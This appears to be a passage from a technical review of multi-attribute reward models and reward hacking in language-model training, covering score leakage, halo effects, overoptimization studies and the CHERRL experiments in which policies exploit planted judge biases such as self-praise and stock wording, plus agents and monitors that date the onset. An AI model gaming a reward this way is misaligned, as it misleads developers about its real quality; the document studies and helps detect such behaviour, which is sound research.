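Training the policy on the preference head alone worked about as well as using all the heads. Developers could therefore leave the attribute heads out of the reward and use them only for monitoring. Their curves would be easier to trust because training wouldn't directly optimize their scores, though the attribute heads would still share a network with the preference head.

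### Designs from 2026

Researchers still build on the designs that ArmoRM and ODIN established, but newer reward models often learn the component scores and the total together. *Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for responses to questions about images. Its reward model has heads for helpfulness, harmlessness and a weighted total, and only the total is used as the reward. GPT-4o labeled the training responses and chose the weights for each prompt.

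On pairs whose labeled scores differed by at least two points, the total score ranked 96.3 percent correctly. A version that froze the first two heads before learning to combine them reached 85.5 percent, and a model with a single score reached 79.1 percent. GPT-4o produced the labels, so these figures measure agreement with GPT-4o.

This design complicates diagnosis because the third head predicts the total directly, so its output may not equal the weighted sum of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The reward can rise while both component scores stay flat, and an engineer then can't attribute the rise to either one. Logging the gap between the predicted total and the weighted sum would at least show when this happens.

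Many training runs now use separate verifiers instead of learned heads for some attributes. A verifier is a program or model that checks one requirement. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) notes that each verifier has its own evidence, such as the correct tool call or the error message from a failed database query. Engineers can log this evidence with the score, and it often shows why a response failed.

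Weights may also change during a run. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the weights according to how far each reward falls short, how much it fluctuates and how quickly it has improved. The method aims to stop easy rewards such as formatting from driving up the total while accuracy stays low. A jump in the total may come from new weights instead of better responses, so the log has to include the weights at every step.

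### Heads, separate models and judges

Adding a separate head for each attribute is the way to get many scores with the least computing resources. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which scores research questions for effort, evidence and grounding, adds a small head for each attribute to a frozen 20-billion-parameter language model. Training the heads takes less than half an hour, and they need only 300 megabytes of memory. The language model must still process every response, but only once, however many heads there are.

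With separate reward models, every attribute requires another pass through a full network. Meta used two for Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Running even a few can take a lot of hardware. To train an 8-billion-parameter policy, *RLAR* (2026) used eight GPUs for the policy and another eight for the reward models. Judges tend to take more compute per score than heads because they read the criteria and often write out their reasoning. Learned scorers can save time by handling several responses together. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) reports that scoring N responses in a single pass is up to N times faster than scoring them one at a time.

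The low cost of heads comes with shared errors. With linear heads, the covariance between two scores is

Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ) = vᵢᵀ Σ vⱼ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden state. If the network represents a confident tone and factual accuracy in nearly the same way, every head that relies on accuracy will also respond to tone. A name on a head therefore doesn't guarantee that it measures that attribute alone. Separate models can still make the same mistakes if they start from the same pretrained network or learn from the same raters. One judge that grades every criterion can likewise bring the same bias to all of them.

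Heads and judges also overlap, because many heads learn from a judge's ratings. UltraFeedback's ratings came from GPT-4, ENCORE's from Llama and Pragma-VL's from GPT-4o. Such heads imitate a judge with less compute and can inherit its errors. HelpSteer avoided GPT-4's ratings partly because nobody had established how biased they were. A held-out evaluator should therefore come from a different model family than any judge that rated the reward model's training data.

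Heads score the same attributes on every prompt, so their logged curves are continuous and easy to compare. But a head gives only a number, and changing an attribute's definition requires new ratings and more training. A judge can explain each verdict, and developers can rewrite a criterion in minutes, although scores from before and after the change are no longer comparable. Developers can use both by logging the heads at every step and sending a sample of responses to a judge whenever a curve moves unexpectedly. They also need to send some responses when nothing seems to have changed, since a head that can't detect an attribute produces a flat curve.

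## Tests of whether the scores measure separate qualities

When several component curves rise together, each is separate evidence that the policy is improving only if the scores respond to different things. Heads that share a network may have leakage, in which a change in one quality moves the score for another quality that has stayed the same. Researchers can look for leakage without training a policy by scoring a fixed set of responses and working out why some scores move together.

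### Overlap in the ratings

Some of the overlap between reward heads comes from the human ratings they are trained on. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85 in HelpSteer to 0.94 in *HelpSteer2*, where either rating accounts for 89 percent of the variance in the other. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 to 0.06. *HelpSteer2* interprets this drop as a sign that verbosity influenced its raters less. But its responses were also different, and more detailed on average, which could have changed the correlation too.

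A correlation of 0.94 has two possible explanations. An answer with wrong facts is usually less useful, so the two ratings should correlate. But raters may also form one overall impression and let it influence every rating. Edward Thorndike described this halo effect in a 1920 paper. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites that paper as a reason to have a judge mark one criterion at a time instead of reading the whole rubric at once.

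Judges' scores also overlap. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) applies factor analysis to GPT-4o's grades on five criteria, looking for a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations among them. Correctness, completeness and style all depend heavily on the same factor, with loadings of about 0.8 each, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Together, the published loadings imply a correlation of about 0.81 between correctness and style. Safety is almost unrelated to that factor. Well-written answers may be correct more often, so these figures don't show how much of the overlap is halo.

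*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) estimates the "residual halo" of 12 judges that graded essays, which is the correlation between a judge's scores for different traits after adjusting for real differences between essays. It averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. Without the adjustment, the correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, mostly because good writers do well on several traits. On these essays, the judges had about as much halo as the more halo-prone human raters. On two other sets of essays, no judge had more halo than the worse of two human raters. Halo varies enough between judges that developers should test the one they plan to use.

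Hosking and colleagues (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested one possible cause by generating responses that varied in assertiveness and complexity and having people mark the errors. Assertiveness skewed the rate of factual errors that people reported, and people preferred the more assertive responses overall. A head trained on ratings like these can learn to link tone with correctness even if it predicts the ratings perfectly.

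### Two rising scores with one cause

Suppose two heads have learned this link:

- correctness score = 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × confident tone
- helpfulness score = 0.5 × usefulness + 0.5 × confident tone

During training, the policy becomes much more confident and slightly less accurate.

| | Step 0 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Usefulness | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Confident tone | 0.30 | 0.80 |
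| Correctness score | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Helpfulness score | 0.45 | 0.70 |

If tone causes the errors in both scores, their agreement in the last two rows is no stronger evidence of a real improvement than one score would be. Suppose each score has a 10 percent chance of rising without a real improvement. Both would do so only 1 percent of the time if the errors were independent, but 10 percent of the time if tone caused them together. Adding a third head with the same flaw wouldn't lower that chance.

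*PersonaFeedback* (2025) has a possible example from a real model. It uses QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2, which has a head for each of HelpSteer2's five attributes, to score pairs of responses, often a general answer and one tailored to a particular user. On the easy pairs, the response people preferred got the higher score for helpfulness in 78 percent of pairs, correctness in 76 percent, coherence in 70 percent, complexity in 73 percent and verbosity in 84 percent. Tailoring an answer to someone doesn't obviously make it more correct. The verbosity score matched people's choices most often, so extra detail may have raised the other scores. But the tailored answers could also have been better in several ways, and the comparison doesn't vary detail on its own.

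### Correlations between heads

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, measured the overlap between attribute scores in ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 attribute heads. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on good HelpSteer responses, had it answer 400 prompts, and scored the answers. The table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in ArmoRM's scores and in people's ratings.

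| Attribute | HelpSteer ratings | HelpSteer2 ratings | ArmoRM scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | −0.16 |

Correctness and coherence correlate more strongly with helpfulness in ArmoRM's scores than in human ratings. Leakage could explain this, but so could differences between the responses or random errors in human ratings, which a head averages out. If independent errors made up 13 percent of the variance in HelpSteer's ratings of both helpfulness and correctness, a true correlation of 0.98 would appear as 0.98 × 0.87 = 0.85. Random error is a less plausible explanation for coherence, because it would have to make up about 44 percent of the variance in the coherence ratings. Whatever the cause, ArmoRM's correctness score adds very little to its helpfulness score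 on these responses, since each accounts for 96 percent of the variance in the other.

A flaw in how the text is generated can also move several scores at once. In a later part of the study, Tsoi and Dönmez trained policies on UltraFeedback ratings, and most of the policies produced long, repetitive answers. When the researchers blocked repetition during generation, without further training, the scores for both attributes they had trained on rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Either ArmoRM penalizes repetition in both scores, or the new answers really were better on both attributes. The researchers say they would need an independent evaluator to tell which explanation is right.

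Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, measured this overlap inside ArmoRM. Nadaf used pairs of responses that tested helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity to find the direction in the hidden state associated with each quality. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosines ranged from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM and from 0.53 to 0.92 in a Skywork reward model, which produces only one score. Separate heads were therefore associated with less overlap between some qualities, but others still had almost identical directions.

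The parts of the network that contributed most to the score also differed more between qualities in ArmoRM than in the Skywork model. This is weaker evidence, because the size of a part's contribution didn't predict what happened when Nadaf replaced its output. The two models were also trained differently, so the number of heads may not explain the differences.

*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests whether a reward model's hidden state contains information about six dimensions of preference. A test like this can reveal that an attribute is missing, but it can't rule out leakage, because a network may represent correctness well while the correctness head also responds to tone.

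Developers could try to prevent overlap by making the heads' scores uncorrelated. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. For each of about 550,000 pairs of responses, they computed the difference in hidden state between the preferred and rejected response. They then applied principal component analysis to find perpendicular directions along which these differences are uncorrelated, and used each direction as a head.

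With a 2-billion-parameter network, one head was the best, or tied for the best, at judging both user-friendliness (80 percent of pairs) and humor (96 percent). Another was the best at judging both storytelling and linguistic creativity. These accuracies are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same pairs to pick the best of 100 heads and to test them. Still, the heads clearly don't each correspond to one named quality. If two qualities are correlated, making their scores uncorrelated means at least one score must measure something else.

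### The four corners of RM-Bench

A better test uses responses in which correctness and length vary separately. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, collected correct and incorrect answers to the same prompts, mostly from GPT-4o, and made a concise and a detailed version of each. If a model's correctness and verbosity scores measure separate qualities, a plot of the two should put each kind of response in its own corner:

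| | Low correctness score | High correctness score |
|---|---|---|
| **High verbosity score** | Detailed and wrong | Detailed and correct |
| **Low verbosity score** | Concise and wrong | Concise and correct |

Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter reward model, gave correctness scores that clearly separated good from bad responses only for safety prompts, where one response might refuse to help build a bomb and the other explain how. In mathematics and code, the scores of correct and incorrect responses overlapped heavily. The model picked the better response 87.5 percent of the time for safety, 59.8 percent for mathematics and 59.4 percent for code, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

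Liu and colleagues conclude that the model has difficulty separating correctness from other factors in these subjects. The overlap by itself shows only that the correctness score misses many errors. Finding leakage would require comparing the correctness scores of the concise and detailed versions of the same answer. The lengths also differ much less in code than in chat. Correct code answers average 503 tokens in the concise version and 628 in the detailed one, while correct chat answers average 40 and 351. Shortening a mathematical solution may also remove steps that make it convincing.

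Other results from RM-Bench are better evidence that style affects the scores. Nemotron picked the correct response 81.0 percent of the time when it had more detail or formatting than the incorrect one, but only 56.1 percent of the time when the incorrect response had the richer style. In one RM-Bench example, a version of the uncertainty-aware reward model by Lou and colleagues gave a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat a reward of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the reward only to 4.47. Adding a vague clause to the wrong sentence raised the reward to 4.66.

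### Changing one attribute at a time

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much a reward would change, on average, if a response gained one attribute and otherwise stayed the same. Comparing responses that have the attribute with responses that lack it can give the wrong answer. If the long responses in a dataset are also more accurate, the measured effect of length will include the effect of accuracy.

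Having a language model rewrite each response to change just one attribute seems to solve this, but the rewriter tends to change other things too. In one experiment, the researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to make each review begin with a consonant, and afterward to change it back. GPT-4o also fixed the typos:

| Version of one review | Begins with a vowel | Has typos | Reward |
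|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The original probably scores two points lower than the first rewrite because of its typos, but comparing them would attribute the difference to beginning with a vowel. The two rewrites score the same because GPT-4o has cleaned up both, so RATE compares only the rewrites.

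The unwanted changes cancel out if they are equally likely whichever way the rewriter changes the attribute, and if their effect on the reward simply adds to the attribute's effect. The film reviews fit these conditions well. As the researchers added more typos, RATE's estimate stayed near zero while the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly negative.

RATE found much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness in several leading reward models than simple comparisons did. NCSOFT researchers had built one of these models to correct several biases in an earlier model, FsfairX, including a preference for length. RATE's estimates suggest that the correction achieved less than it seemed to, and that the new model may penalize complexity. Reber and colleagues think much of what people call length bias could be an artifact of simple comparisons.

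In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) edit responses along 15 attributes, including correctness, assertiveness and verbosity, and record which edits reverse the reward model's preference. They point out that splitting a reward into aspect scores doesn't explain why a model gives those scores. Their method makes a single edit per attribute, so unwanted changes in an edit could account for some of the reversals.

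Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that the direction of length bias varied between reward models. They tested five models on school mathematics problems, each with an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer and a verbose correct answer. The oldest model favored verbose answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, were more likely to choose the incorrect answer when the correct one was verbose. A language model wrote the verbose versions, and the researchers did not use a second rewrite to cancel unwanted changes, so something other than length may explain part of the effect.

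The same study found that reward models prefer confident answers, as Hosking and colleagues found people do. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. The models also favored agreement with the user. On questions they could otherwise answer, they preferred a user's wrong suggestion in 24 to 63 percent of cases, depending on the model.

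Fein and colleagues then tried to remove each bias from the hidden state h. They averaged the hidden states of responses with and without a feature such as hedging, took the direction p from one average to the other, scaled it to length one, and subtracted the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (p · h)p.

A linear head that reads h′ no longer responds to movement along p. This change reduced the effects of length and hedging, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was between 69.3 and 70.1 percent, compared with 70.1 percent before. The change didn't work for agreement with the user, seemingly because the models represent agreement and correctness in overlapping ways. Reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems.

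All five models produce a single score, but the method could also be used in models with several heads. Developers would have to choose which heads take h′ as input, because removing the length direction for every head would also disable the one meant to measure verbosity.

### Telling leakage from real correlation

Good answers are often good in several ways, which is the usual defense of correlated scores. The theory by Zhang and colleagues depends on this, but it also assumes that errors in the preference labels are correlated with errors in the attribute labels, as a halo effect would cause. Some of the correlation in their model therefore comes from shared mistakes.

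In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits with several methods and comparing the correlations. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) lists their main criteria. Scores for the same trait from two methods should correlate, and more strongly than either method's scores for different traits correlate with each other. A model's correctness head would fail this test if its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the helpfulness head's scores but only 0.50 with a human panel's correctness ratings.

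Developers can also check whether a head adds information beyond what the other heads provide. *AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026) runs this kind of test on measures that might overlap with existing ones. For a reward model, the test would be whether the correctness score helps predict people's correctness ratings once the helpfulness score is known.

Both checks have the same weakness. If people and reward models both favor confident wording, the scores can agree with human ratings because of the wording rather than the quality being scored. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple models using only the surface form of responses. These models reproduced 67.4 percent of the human votes in MT-Bench, a common test of chat models. Chen and colleagues argue that a valid judge's verdict must stay the same after an edit that preserves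 the quality in question and must change after a small edit that alters it.

Running these tests on every head can separate leakage from real correlation. In the earlier example, making a response 0.5 more confident without changing its content would raise the correctness score by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, all of it leakage because accuracy hasn't changed. Correcting a false claim without changing the tone should raise the correctness score, and it may rightly raise the helpfulness score too, because a correct answer is often more useful. Since one edit can rightly change several scores, developers have to decide beforehand which scores each edit ought to change, and have people check that the edit did what the developers intended. Rewriting twice, as in RATE, helps remove unwanted changes, but people still have to judge the quality of the rewrites.

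Passing these tests on fixed data doesn't guarantee that a head will stay valid when a policy trains against its score. As with ODIN's quality head, the policy's responses keep changing, and the tests cover only the edits that someone thought to make. Reber and colleagues say it isn't clear how a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute affects the behavior of a policy trained on it. In *RM-Bench*, Liu and colleagues compared the results of four reward models with the performance of the policies trained on them, and found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) across mathematics, code and safety tasks. Developers can reduce the risk by repeating the edits on responses from later checkpoints, where a new leak would show up as a score that changes after an edit that previously didn't affect it.

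## Experiments with planted flaws and known true scores

To measure how well a score stays accurate while a policy trains against it, researchers need a true score to compare it with at every checkpoint. Some build artificial setups in which they define the true score themselves. Others plant a flaw in the reward and check whether the policy learns to exploit it.

### A larger reward model as the truth

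Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the design that most later studies copy. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. For each of 100,000 pairs of responses, the response with the higher gold score was labeled as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a policy against one of the small models, the proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. Because the gold score is defined as the true score, any difference between the two scores is the proxy's error.

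The proxy score kept climbing during training, while the gold score climbed, peaked and fell. The gold score's path fits a simple formula:

gold score = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. According to this formula, the gold score peaks when log d = α/β − 1. The whole gain is gone once d is about 2.7 times as large as at the peak, which means a KL divergence about 7.4 times as large.

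When the researchers instead sampled n responses and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the formula was d(α − βd). Under this formula, the gain falls to zero at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks. They chose the formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons improved gold scores. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked. A KL penalty worked no better than stopping early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

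Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average,

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

extra points of gold score. If the two variances are equal, the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy score, but it never falls. A fall requires a more systematic error, such as a type of response that the proxy overrates and the policy learns to write.

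Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, found one source of such errors. They sorted a policy's responses by whether every word choice had support in the proxy's training data. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9 percent of pairs with supported responses, but only 58.1 percent of pairs with unsupported ones (chance is 50 percent). Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so the proxy was least reliable on the responses the policy was learning to write.

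Other studies have repeated the design with different models and remedies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combines several proxies, though Dai and colleagues point out that they may all make the same mistakes on unfamiliar responses. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi retrained the proxy four times on the latest policy's responses. Overoptimization shrank with each round, most when they kept the old comparisons alongside the new ones, but a small amount remained after the fourth round in every version.

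### Thresholds for separate components

Gao and colleagues optimized a single score. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, asked where each component of a combined reward stops being useful. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. The reward had two components:

- METEOR compares the line with the one a person wrote, based on matching words, synonyms and phrasing.
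- The intent score is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines the same purpose, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

The true score was the average of six other automatic measures, three of overlap with the human line and three of diversity. The researchers chose these measures because the average fell when training pushed either component too far. The experiment can therefore show where overoptimization begins in this setup and what might prevent it, but not how often it happens.

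They located the thresholds as follows:

1. They trained some policies on METEOR alone and others on intent alone, without a KL penalty.
2. During each run, they recorded both component scores and the true score.
3. They plotted the true score against the component in training. The component's value at the peak is its threshold, which they call a proxy point.
4. They also fitted a surface to the true score as a function of both components, and took its highest point as a joint pair of thresholds.

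The joint thresholds differed from those found by training on one component at a time. The researchers attribute the difference to correlation between the components. An invented example shows how correlation could cause this. Suppose the true score is (m − m²) + (i − i²), where m and i are the two component scores, both starting at zero. The best value of each is 0.5. If training on m leaves i at zero, the true score peaks at m = 0.5. But if i rises half as fast as m, the true score peaks at m = 0.6, because between 0.5 and 0.6 the gain from raising i outweighs the loss from raising m.

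A threshold read from one component curve therefore depends on what the other components did in the same run. Moskovitz and colleagues didn't vary the correlation, so they can't rule out that the value of one component depended on the level of the other, which would also shift the thresholds. Whatever the reason for the difference, the joint thresholds worked better than the separate ones in later training runs.

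To use the thresholds, the researchers replaced the fixed weights with constraints. In their best version, training minimizes the KL divergence from the starting policy, subject to

average METEOR = 0.23 and average intent = 0.48.

During training, each component's weight rises when its score is below its threshold and falls when the score is above it. The weight can become negative, which pushes the score back down. Once both scores reach their thresholds, training mainly pulls the policy back toward the starting model.

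This version achieved a higher true score than ordinary training with fixed weights, even though the researchers used ten runs to choose those weights, the same number they used to find the thresholds. Lowering the thresholds by 10 percent made the true score rise faster at first but level off at a lower value. Raising them by 10 percent also gave worse results, because training pushed the components past the point where they were useful.

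With these constraints, a component's curve flattens at its threshold by design, so engineers can learn more from the curve of its weight. A negative weight, for example, means that training is holding down a score that would otherwise be too high. In one version, which maximized both components but capped them at their thresholds, the weights and scores swung widely within a single run. Averaging several runs can hide these swings.

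The method would be hard to apply to a chatbot because finding the thresholds requires the true score. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried adjusting the thresholds during a single run, which saved a lot of computing but still relied on the true score. Dai and colleagues object that such limits keep the policy near its starting point even where the reward is still reliable. Moskovitz and colleagues also used only two components in their experiment, and they call for tests with more.

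### Rebuilding a reward from visible features

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, used a gold model to work out what a reward needs to contain. They built rewards from features anyone can inspect, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy on each reward, and checked whether the score from a 34-billion-parameter gold model rose with the reward. They started with length (word count divided by 100) and multiplied in other features one at a time. The table gives the rank correlation between the training reward and the gold score across checkpoints for two datasets.

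| Reward | Anthropic-HH | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| Length × lack of repetition | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Length × lack of repetition × relevance to the question | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| As above, but similarity to a reference answer replaces length and relevance for questions with a fixed answer | 0.99 | 0.97 |

When length was the only reward, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell for the rest of the run. An earlier study had found that length worked well as a reward, but its runs lasted no more than 400 steps. A flawed component can therefore look harmless in a short run.

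Features outside the reward help explain the decline. On Anthropic-HH, the policy trained on length wrote answers averaging 351 tokens, up from 126 before training. Its repetition score rose from 0.05 to 0.32, and the share of on-topic sentences fell from 85.9 to 76.5 percent. With the full reward, the figures were 243 tokens, 0.09 and 85.1 percent, close to those of a policy trained directly on the gold score. An engineer who logged repetition and relevance without rewarding them could have noticed the problem. But Kim and Seo report these figures only for finished policies, so it isn't clear how early in training the changes would have appeared.

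*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes damage to true quality as inevitable once optimization against an imperfect reward goes far enough. These runs don't support so strong a claim. With the full reward, the gold score trended upward for 5,000 steps, and in longer runs with other policies it leveled off and fluctuated over 10,000 steps. It might have fallen later, but it held up much longer under this simple and obviously incomplete reward than under a reward for length alone.

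Kim and Seo's results also show that the gold score can rise while the policy gets much worse at tasks the gold model doesn't measure. On AlpacaFarm, training directly on the gold score raised the policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 23.2 to 44.0 percent, but halved its score on a collection of other language tasks, from 34.9 to 17.3. Training on the full set of visible features raised the win rate to 37.2 percent and left the other score unchanged.

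### A clean judge with a planted bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known flaw in a judge. Their environment, CHERRL, trains Qwen3-4B, a policy with 4 billion parameters, using GRPO. The total reward is

total = clean score + 0.5 × bonus.

An ordinary judge grades the response against a rubric to produce the clean score, which lies between 0 and 1. A second judge looks for one planted feature, and the bonus is 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers used four features:

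- wording, such as the phrase "feel free" or the word "empower";
- tone, such as blessings and warm closing lines;
- self-praise, such as a closing note that the answer meets every requirement;
- format, such as a fixed three-part structure.

Testing each feature on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for answering health questions, gave eight settings. The policy exploited the bonus in six of them. It didn't learn to use the tone feature on the instruction dataset or the format feature on the health dataset.

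The researchers used two signals to define the onset of exploitation. The first is the average gap between the total and the clean score. Because the clean score cancels out, this gap is half the share of responses that earn the bonus, so a gap of 0.10 means that 20 percent of responses earn it. The second is how often the feature appears among responses with a total of at least 0.99, which the researchers measured with text-matching rules instead of the judge. They smoothed both signals over five steps and looked for the first step at which both exceeded their thresholds. They repeated this for 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common step as the onset.

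The table shows the six settings in which exploitation occurred. The last column gives the trained policy's score on a benchmark for the same kind of task, IFBench for instructions and HealthBench for health.

| Dataset and feature | Odds ratio | Onset step | Range across thresholds | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 | 43.2 |
| Health, wording | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 | 44.4 |
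| Instructions, wording | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 | 27.3 |
| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 | 36.1 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 | 23.7 |

Without a planted bias, training raised the instruction score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the health score from 42.8 to 47.4. All six biased runs ended below the corresponding unbiased run. The three biased instruction policies and the self-praising health policy also scored lower than the untrained model, while the other two biased health policies still improved slightly on it. Exploitation can therefore reduce the gain from training without making the policy worse than the untrained model.

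A general test might not have revealed the problem. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising instruction policy scored 10.5 and the policy trained without a bias scored 8.5. The researchers suggest that the judge may favor answers that show some of the habits the policies picked up.

### Why some shortcuts appear sooner

The odds ratio compares how often a feature appears in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A response is successful if its clean score is above 0.5. If 20 percent of successful responses and 10 percent of unsuccessful ones have the feature, the ratio is (0.20/0.80) / (0.10/0.90) = 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature is less common in successful responses. Wang and colleagues found that exploitation tended to start later when this ratio was lower.

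The covariance rule gives a reason to expect this. If a share p of responses have the feature, the share changes at the rate

p(1 − p) × (0.5 + m₁ − m₀),

where m₁ and m₀ are the average clean scores with and without the feature. In the idealized setting, a shortcut spreads as long as it costs less than 0.5 points of clean score. It spreads twice as fast if it comes with a gain of 0.1 as it does if it comes with a loss of 0.2, because the second factor is 0.6 instead of 0.3.

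The formula also shows that rare shortcuts spread slowly. At p = 0.01, the first factor is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 at p = 0.5. GRPO can't reinforce a feature that no response in a group has. This fits the researchers' explanation that the two settings showed no exploitation because the features were too rare for the policy to find in time.

The evidence for the odds ratio is weaker than the researchers suggest. They report that the pattern held when they changed the size of the bonus, but their figures include exceptions. With a bonus of 0.3, format in instructions had a higher odds ratio than wording in health answers (0.88 versus 0.79) but a later onset (step 316 versus step 133). With a bonus of 1.0, the order of onset again contradicted the pattern.

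A shortcut that the policy can't easily produce also spreads slowly after the onset. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to use the features, it managed the format 66 percent of the time and each of the others at least 95 percent. In training, the share of top-scoring responses that used the format took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 percent, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. The share with the health wording rose from 20 to 60 percent in under 30 steps. A slowly rising component curve may therefore reflect a difficult behavior, even if the reward for it is large.

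### Finding the onset in an ordinary log

CHERRL logs the clean score and the bonus separately, so exploitation is easy to see when the total rises while the clean score falls.

Developers don't have this split in ordinary training, because a judge's bias is mixed into its scores. Scoring each criterion separately doesn't isolate the bias. If a judge marks a criterion as met because the response claims to meet it, self-praise looks like progress on that criterion.

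The researchers therefore tested how well a language-model agent could find the onset without the split. The agent saw the prompts, rubrics, outputs and total scores at each training step, but not the clean scores or the bonuses. It could choose which steps to read, and it could write programs to count phrases. In successful cases, it compared early and late outputs, guessed at a shortcut, measured the shortcut's frequency at several steps, and looked more closely at the steps around the point where that frequency rose.

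They compared the agent with a simpler monitor that used the same language model to read the policy's reasoning and answers. This monitor sampled three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step with no memory of the others.

| Dataset and feature | Reference onset | Agent | Step-by-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, tone | 68 | 75 | missed |
| Health, wording | 91 | 86 | missed |
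| Instructions, wording | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 454 | missed |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |

The agent found an onset in all six runs and was off by an average of 20 steps. Most of the error came from the format run, where its answer still fell within the range that different thresholds produced. The monitor missed three runs, and giving it the total scores didn't help. The monitor also used only about 0.1 million tokens per run, while the agent used 1.7 million, so these results don't show how much of the agent's advantage came from comparing steps.

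General-purpose coding agents with access to the same files also raised an alarm in all six runs, but they located the onset less accurately than the specialized agent did.

Even when the agent got the date right, it sometimes misidentified the flaw. In the health run where the planted flaw was tone, it blamed padding with comments about the answer. A developer who trusted that diagnosis might have corrected the wrong part of the judge. Once an agent suggests a shortcut, developers can count how often it appears at every checkpoint and plot the count as another component curve, without including it in the reward. They can then read some of the responses to check that the shortcut is what the judge favors.

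Before relying on such an agent, developers would need to know how often it raises false alarms in healthy runs and how well it detects exploitation during training. The test measured neither, because all six runs contained exploitation and the agent had complete logs. The shortcut was most obvious in the last outputs, so detecting the problem at step 75 of a live run would be harder than dating it to that step afterward.

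### Errors in the clean judge

The clean score in CHERRL comes from another judge. To check it, two of the researchers graded responses from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale. The judge's error doesn't affect the gap between total and clean score, because the clean score cancels out. But if the error grew in one direction during training, it could hide a fall in quality of about 0.095 or create the appearance of one.

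The policy can also exploit the clean judge, and CHERRL would record the result as an improvement. Mahmoud and colleagues saw a policy exploit the unplanted errors of a weak training judge, and CHERRL does not prevent this.

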